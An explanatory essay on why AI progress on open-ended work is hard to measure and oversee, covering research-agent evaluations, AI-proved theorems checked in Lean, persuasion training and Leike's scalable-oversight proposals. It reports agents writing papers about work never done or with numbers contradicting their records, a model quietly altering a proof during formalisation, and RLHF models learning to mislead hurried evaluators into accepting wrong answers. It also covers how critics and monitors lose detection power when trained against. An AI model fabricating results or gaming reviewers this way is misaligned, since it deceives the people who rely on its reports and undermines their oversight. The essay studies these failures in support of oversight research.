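Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They base this partly on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. The agent had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. The researchers who wrote the papers graded its work 2 and 1 on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

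According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a translation of a report in *Nature*, the agent did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, did not go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. One grader complained that it had tried a few signals inside a network, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could.

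The same group had earlier asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded after one avoidable intervention, which it needed because it had forgotten where some credentials were. That task was also long and messy, but it had a clear end.

Two rejected papers show a gap at one moment, and only repeated tests could show that it is growing. The graders had answered the same questions themselves, which made them unusually well informed but perhaps attached to their own approach. A larger test had a similar result. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own work and listed the conditions a paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions,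 and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

The lack of a verifier is probably not the only cause, since agents can struggle with research even when its result is easy to measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Such a technique can be scored by how much it improves performance. The best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

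### How a pass mark hides progress

One researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment in which two programs debate which digit an image shows. The programs take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and a small network picks the winner after seeing six pixels. Each model made three attempts. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

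When each attempt was judged as a whole, almost all failed until GPT-5, and then most succeeded, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some of the later failures, by GPT-4.1 and o3, looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate.

Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. The table assumes that a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently and with the same probability.

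| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Attempts that meet all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |

A model's improvement from 50 to 80 percent is a large gain, but someone who looks only for complete successes would hardly notice it and would then see the smaller gain from 80 to 95 percent as a breakthrough.

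The experiment also suggests that a task can seem unverifiable because models are still too weak at it. In 2023, models' attempts were so far from correct that checking them would have shown little difference between them, and the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Once models could write partial versions, the same 14 requirements could be used to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. But this was a single programming task, and the researcher could derive the requirements from a published solution. Nobody has a similar list for choosing a research question that will matter in ten years.

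Welleck's result could hide progress in the same way. If a paper had to meet ten conditions and agents met each one independently 60 percent of the time, a batch of 135 papers would have about a 44 percent chance of containing none that met all ten. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models was useful, and that verdict could hide progress too. The integrity failures are harder to explain this way, because a paper that reports work nobody did is not close to succeeding.

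Test scores can also exaggerate progress. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that passed a benchmark's tests. Part of the gap may therefore come from overly generous scores on verifiable tasks.

When a model is scored against human answers, its score can fall as it improves. Cunningham points out that many benchmarks treat people's labels as the truth. If 8 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that copies the labellers' mistakes scores 100 percent and one that is always right scores 92. For open-ended work, expert opinion is often the only measure, so when scores stop rising, either the model has stopped improving or the experts can no longer see the improvement.

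## Which abilities can outrun human oversight

Two questions help distinguish a system that has stalled from one whose progress experts can no longer see. The first is whether training can separate good work from bad, and the second is whether people can do so by examining the work themselves. The answers can differ, which gives four cases.

| | People can judge the work | People cannot judge the work |
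|---|---|---|
| Strong training signal | Short programs with thorough tests | Long formal proofs, possibly persuasion |
| Weak training signal | Research papers | Long-run strategy, much of alignment research |

Short programs are the easiest to oversee. Unit tests supply the reward, and a programmer can read the code and catch mistakes that the tests miss.

The training signal for research papers is weak because expert judgment is slow. The researchers who graded an agent's two papers could say what was wrong with them, but if each evaluation takes four hours, 100,000 evaluations would keep 200 people busy for a year. Agents may therefore improve slowly at this work, but people can still judge how fast they are improving.

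### A proof that people can trust without following it

AI mathematics has already gone further than most people can follow. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The task is to find whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings of n switches takes up to 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm could do fundamentally better, and every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

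Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out a less important factor, it is

2^(constant × n × log log n/√(log n)) steps

The exponent grows with n, but it is a shrinking fraction of n and eventually drops below cn, however small c is. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the fraction is 75 percent for 2^64 switches and 31 percent for 2^1,024.

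According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

Both results come with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Fortnow had not verified the argument but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. This is reasonable because the checker applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it and however hard it is to read. Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs, so human understanding may catch up.

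Mathematicians relied on proofs they couldn't follow long before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits to having given up on fully understanding several famous results and trusting the authors and other readers instead. Fortnow also recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult lemma, then being unable to explain the intuition behind it to an adviser. Checking a proof is different from understanding it, and the proof assistant Lean only does the checking.

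### What the check leaves out

A proof checker can confirm only the statement it is given. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement with the intended theorem and found that it was correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper. He also calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves the paper's bound does something cleverer than trying every setting only for inputs with at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is true, but it does not make real scheduling problems easier, and checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed that.

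The written argument can also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting proof.

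Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest formal version requires five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who borrows the paper's stronger estimate is relying on a result that hasn't been checked in Lean.

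They also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text. But a theorem's final statement is often short enough for an expert to compare with its formal version, as Szeider did.

The same limit applies to programs. A proof that a banking program never loses money in a transfer does not show that only the account holder can order the transfer, unless somebody thought to include that requirement in the specification.

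### Papers that outpace their authors

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Bill Gasarch writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that most of the AI-written papers released that month were hard to read, even for experts.

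Conferences face the same problem with papers that people submit under their own names. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains the conference's 2027 rules in *Explaining the New Policies*. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. People who write such papers would probably struggle to answer questions after a talk.

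STOC therefore limits authors to five submissions each, publishes every submission with its authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose how. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes and reflect the authors' own understanding, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

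The rules are also a response to the number of papers. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, while STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665. Even if only one member reads each paper, a committee of 99 has about 17 papers per member instead of 8. Many of the extra papers may be good. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI is more frequently producing, almost entirely on its own, work comparable in quality to papers at major conferences.

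A video can show that someone is able to explain a result, but it is weak evidence that the result is correct. The committee calls its rules experiments, but they show that experts in at least one field now treat understanding as something to test separately from the quality of the paper.

### When the reward is approval

Few kinds of work have a proof checker, and people's approval often takes its place. One reward can then train two abilities, doing the task well and convincing people that one has. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

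In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One had learned from general preferences on a public website where people compare chatbots, and the other from people's judgments of such arguments. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote programs. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study showed that people usually tried only two or three simple tests.

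The researchers then hired people to judge answers the model gave before and after training, without telling them which was which. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code. Correct verdicts earned higher pay. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
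|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the reward model trained on verdicts, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time on two-option questions, where random guessing would have been wrong 50 percent of the time. Nobody had intended to train the model to mislead. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted flaws did no better than chance here.

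Three minutes is not enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully, and evaluators with an hour would almost certainly have caught more. The experiment is therefore good evidence about hurried reviewers but weaker evidence about careful ones. The programming reward was also a proxy for human ratings, though it agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. Later work on rubrics found a similar pattern with language models as judges.

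### Does persuasion have a low ceiling?

Winning approval for wrong answers is a form of persuasion, so the danger to oversight depends partly on how persuasive a system can become. Some people doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible. Famous politicians usually rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and hardly any succeeded again in a different political environment. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. Above a fairly low level of skill, salespeople succeed mostly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. On this view, high skill ceilings are rare and occur in formal domains like chess and mathematics, which have clear rules and little noise, whereas social life is noisy and people resist when they notice someone trying to manipulate them.

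If coin flips decided some chess games, the better player would win less often, but this noise wouldn't limit how good play could get. The politicians' records are also weak evidence, because a person gets only a few chances to win high office and luck affects each one.

A better version of the doubt separates how much of an outcome is chance, how much someone could in principle predict, and how much knowledge the prediction requires. In archaeology, establishing one fact about the distant past can take enormous expertise. If persuasion is like that, much better persuasion could be possible, but extra intelligence would still improve it little.

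Others share this doubt about speeches to a crowd but not about private conversations. A politician has to give everyone the same speech, and often keeps it vague so that nobody disagrees. An AI system could talk to each voter for 15 minutes and raise the points that voter already believes and cares about. It would not need to be much better than a talented human at any single conversation, because no human can hold millions of them.

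Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned records of people persuading one another into training environments, and found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive in those environments. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, addressed the problem of late rewards by rewarding each turn of a conversation. Their policy talks to a simulated listener, a language model with fixed parameters. After each turn, the method infers the listener's state from the probabilities the listener gives to possible answers, and sets the reward accordingly.

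No such readout exists for a human listener, and a policy trained this way may learn what persuades only the simulation. Researchers can also run experiments on people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a political study with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues, which examined whether persuasive gains come from a model's size or from how developers train and prompt it. The study's training method included best-of-n selection, with another model as the judge.

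Samples this large can average out a lot of noise. If the participants were split evenly between two versions of a message, and about half of each group changed their minds, a difference of 0.7 percentage points between the groups would be two standard errors. A company with millions of users could detect much smaller effects. Persuasion is therefore probably one of the abilities that training can measure, at least for opinions that people report soon after a conversation. Lasting changes of mind take longer to measure.

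None of this establishes that models can become far more persuasive than the best humans, but oversight could suffer long before that point. The models that misled evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had only a few minutes to decide.

### Strategy and alignment research

A 30-year plan to protect a river delta from rising seas produces one result, long after any training run has ended, and that result depends heavily on the weather. Experts who compare two such plans today may disagree about which is better, and they have few finished examples to learn from. A system could still get better at planning through pretraining or transfer, but nobody could measure the improvement reliably. If developers rewarded the system for plans that a panel liked, they would partly be training it to persuade the panel.

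Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, has some of the same difficulties. Parts of it are easy to check, as when researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether a monitoring method finds it. It is much harder to tell whether the method will work on a system more capable than any that exists, or whether a proposed research direction matters. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) says that what counts as good alignment research is a really difficult question.

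Developers can reward a system for programs that run and proofs that pass a checker, but for much of alignment research they have to rely on reviewers' approval. The abilities that need oversight could therefore improve faster than the methods for overseeing them. Reviewers might not notice, because training a system on their approval also makes its weak research more convincing.

The worry is strongest if reinforcement learning drives most progress, because better pretraining should help with both kinds of work. It applies less to the ordinary programming and statistics that make up much of alignment research.

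Leike proposes that people start by judging alignment research written by an AI system instead of writing it all themselves. If judging is easier than writing, they can train a system that does slightly better research than they do. That system then helps them judge its successor's work and improve the successor's alignment. People would only need to align a system they can trust enough to take the next step, rather than align a vastly superhuman system directly.

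### Is checking easier than producing?

The whole plan depends on this premise, which Leike says holds for alignment research in particular. Leike also argues that if misbehaviour is easier to detect than to carry out, a monitor using its full ability could catch misbehaviour by a system of similar size.

In the 3-SAT problem, the premise holds when someone presents a setting of the switches, because anyone can go through the conditions and confirm that it meets them all, however long it took to find. The premise may not hold when someone claims that no setting works, because no known short check would confirm this for every set of conditions.

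Critics of the premise that checking work is easier than producing it offer counterexamples. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it stops. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is very hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

Defenders reply that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every submission. If an author can't show that a program stops, the reviewer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Someone who claims that 8,633 is the product of two primes can supply 89 and 97, which the reviewer can check with a short multiplication. If any kind of evidence is allowed, checking never has to be harder than producing, because the reviewer can repeat the author's method. But checking may not be any easier either, since repeating a long search takes as much work as doing it the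 first time.

Sending doubtful work back also fails if the reviewer doesn't realise it is doubtful. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators reported how confident they were, and they more often confidently accepted wrong answers after the model was trained. Training a policy on their verdicts rewards it for errors that don't make them hesitate.

Security is the hardest everyday example because a reviewer has to rule out every hole in a program, while an attacker needs only one. Defenders of the premise point out that a specific hole is usually easy to confirm once described, so AI systems could search for holes and people could check the reports. This would help, but fixing every reported hole does not show that none remain, and each fix may create another.

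Ordinary experience may make the premise look safer than it is. People tend to delegate tasks whose results they can check, so those are the tasks they remember. Because undetected failures are not recorded, the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare.

The premise seems right for claims that something exists, such as a solution, a bug or a counterexample, as long as the producer has to supply it. It is much less likely to hold for claims that something is absent. Many of the most important claims in alignment are of this kind, such as the claim that a system will not act against its users in any situation it might encounter.

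### Critics, debate and smaller pieces

A trained critic helps people check that work has no flaws by doing part of the search and making specific claims that they can verify. Leike describes one that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. People inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them, and the critic learned to point out such bugs. It missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, though the test bugs came from the same source as the training bugs.

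The more important test was whether the critic helped people recognise faulty programs when they could not run them. With its help, they did somewhat better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike expected stronger models to make better critics, and the trained proof verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 later supported this for mathematics.

A clean report is more reassuring when the critic's detection rate is high. If half of all plans contain a serious flaw and the critic finds 90 percent of these flaws without false alarms, a plan with a clean report still has about a 9 percent chance of being flawed. If training against the critic lowers its detection rate to 30 percent, that chance rises to 41 percent, but the clean reports look the same. One way to measure the detection rate is to plant flaws, but Leike warns that it is difficult to make planted flaws resemble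 natural ones.

Another approach trains the system to write work that is easier to check. Leike's team trained three models on school mathematics problems. The team rewarded an honest prover for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. As training progressed, people who had 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the honest prover's work. When the team rewarded only correct answers, people became less accurate, so even a perfect reward for the result can make work harder to oversee. However, the honest prover solved far fewer problems than a model could have solved with ordinary training.

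In a debate, two systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments before a judge. In one experiment, programs argued about which digit an image showed. The judge may not need to understand the whole subject if one side can narrow the dispute to a point that is easy to check. This works as long as a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. It could fail when exposing the claim takes expertise the judge lacks, or when both systems make the same mistake.

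People can also break a large piece of work into parts small enough to check, but this gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If a report has 50 parts and the reviewer wrongly objects to 2 percent of sound parts, about 64 percent of flawless reports will get at least one unjustified objection, and somebody has to resolve each one. Checking parts separately can also miss flaws in how they fit together. For example, two security teams may each approve their half of a building because each assumes that the other is watching the connecting door.

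OpenAI tested whether strong models can learn the right lesson from imperfect supervision by training large models on labels from smaller ones. The large models clearly outperformed their supervisors on a range of standard language tasks, but only barely when predicting which answer people would prefer. Leike takes the preference result as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will not scale to systems more capable than the people who give it, while noting that people make different mistakes from small models.
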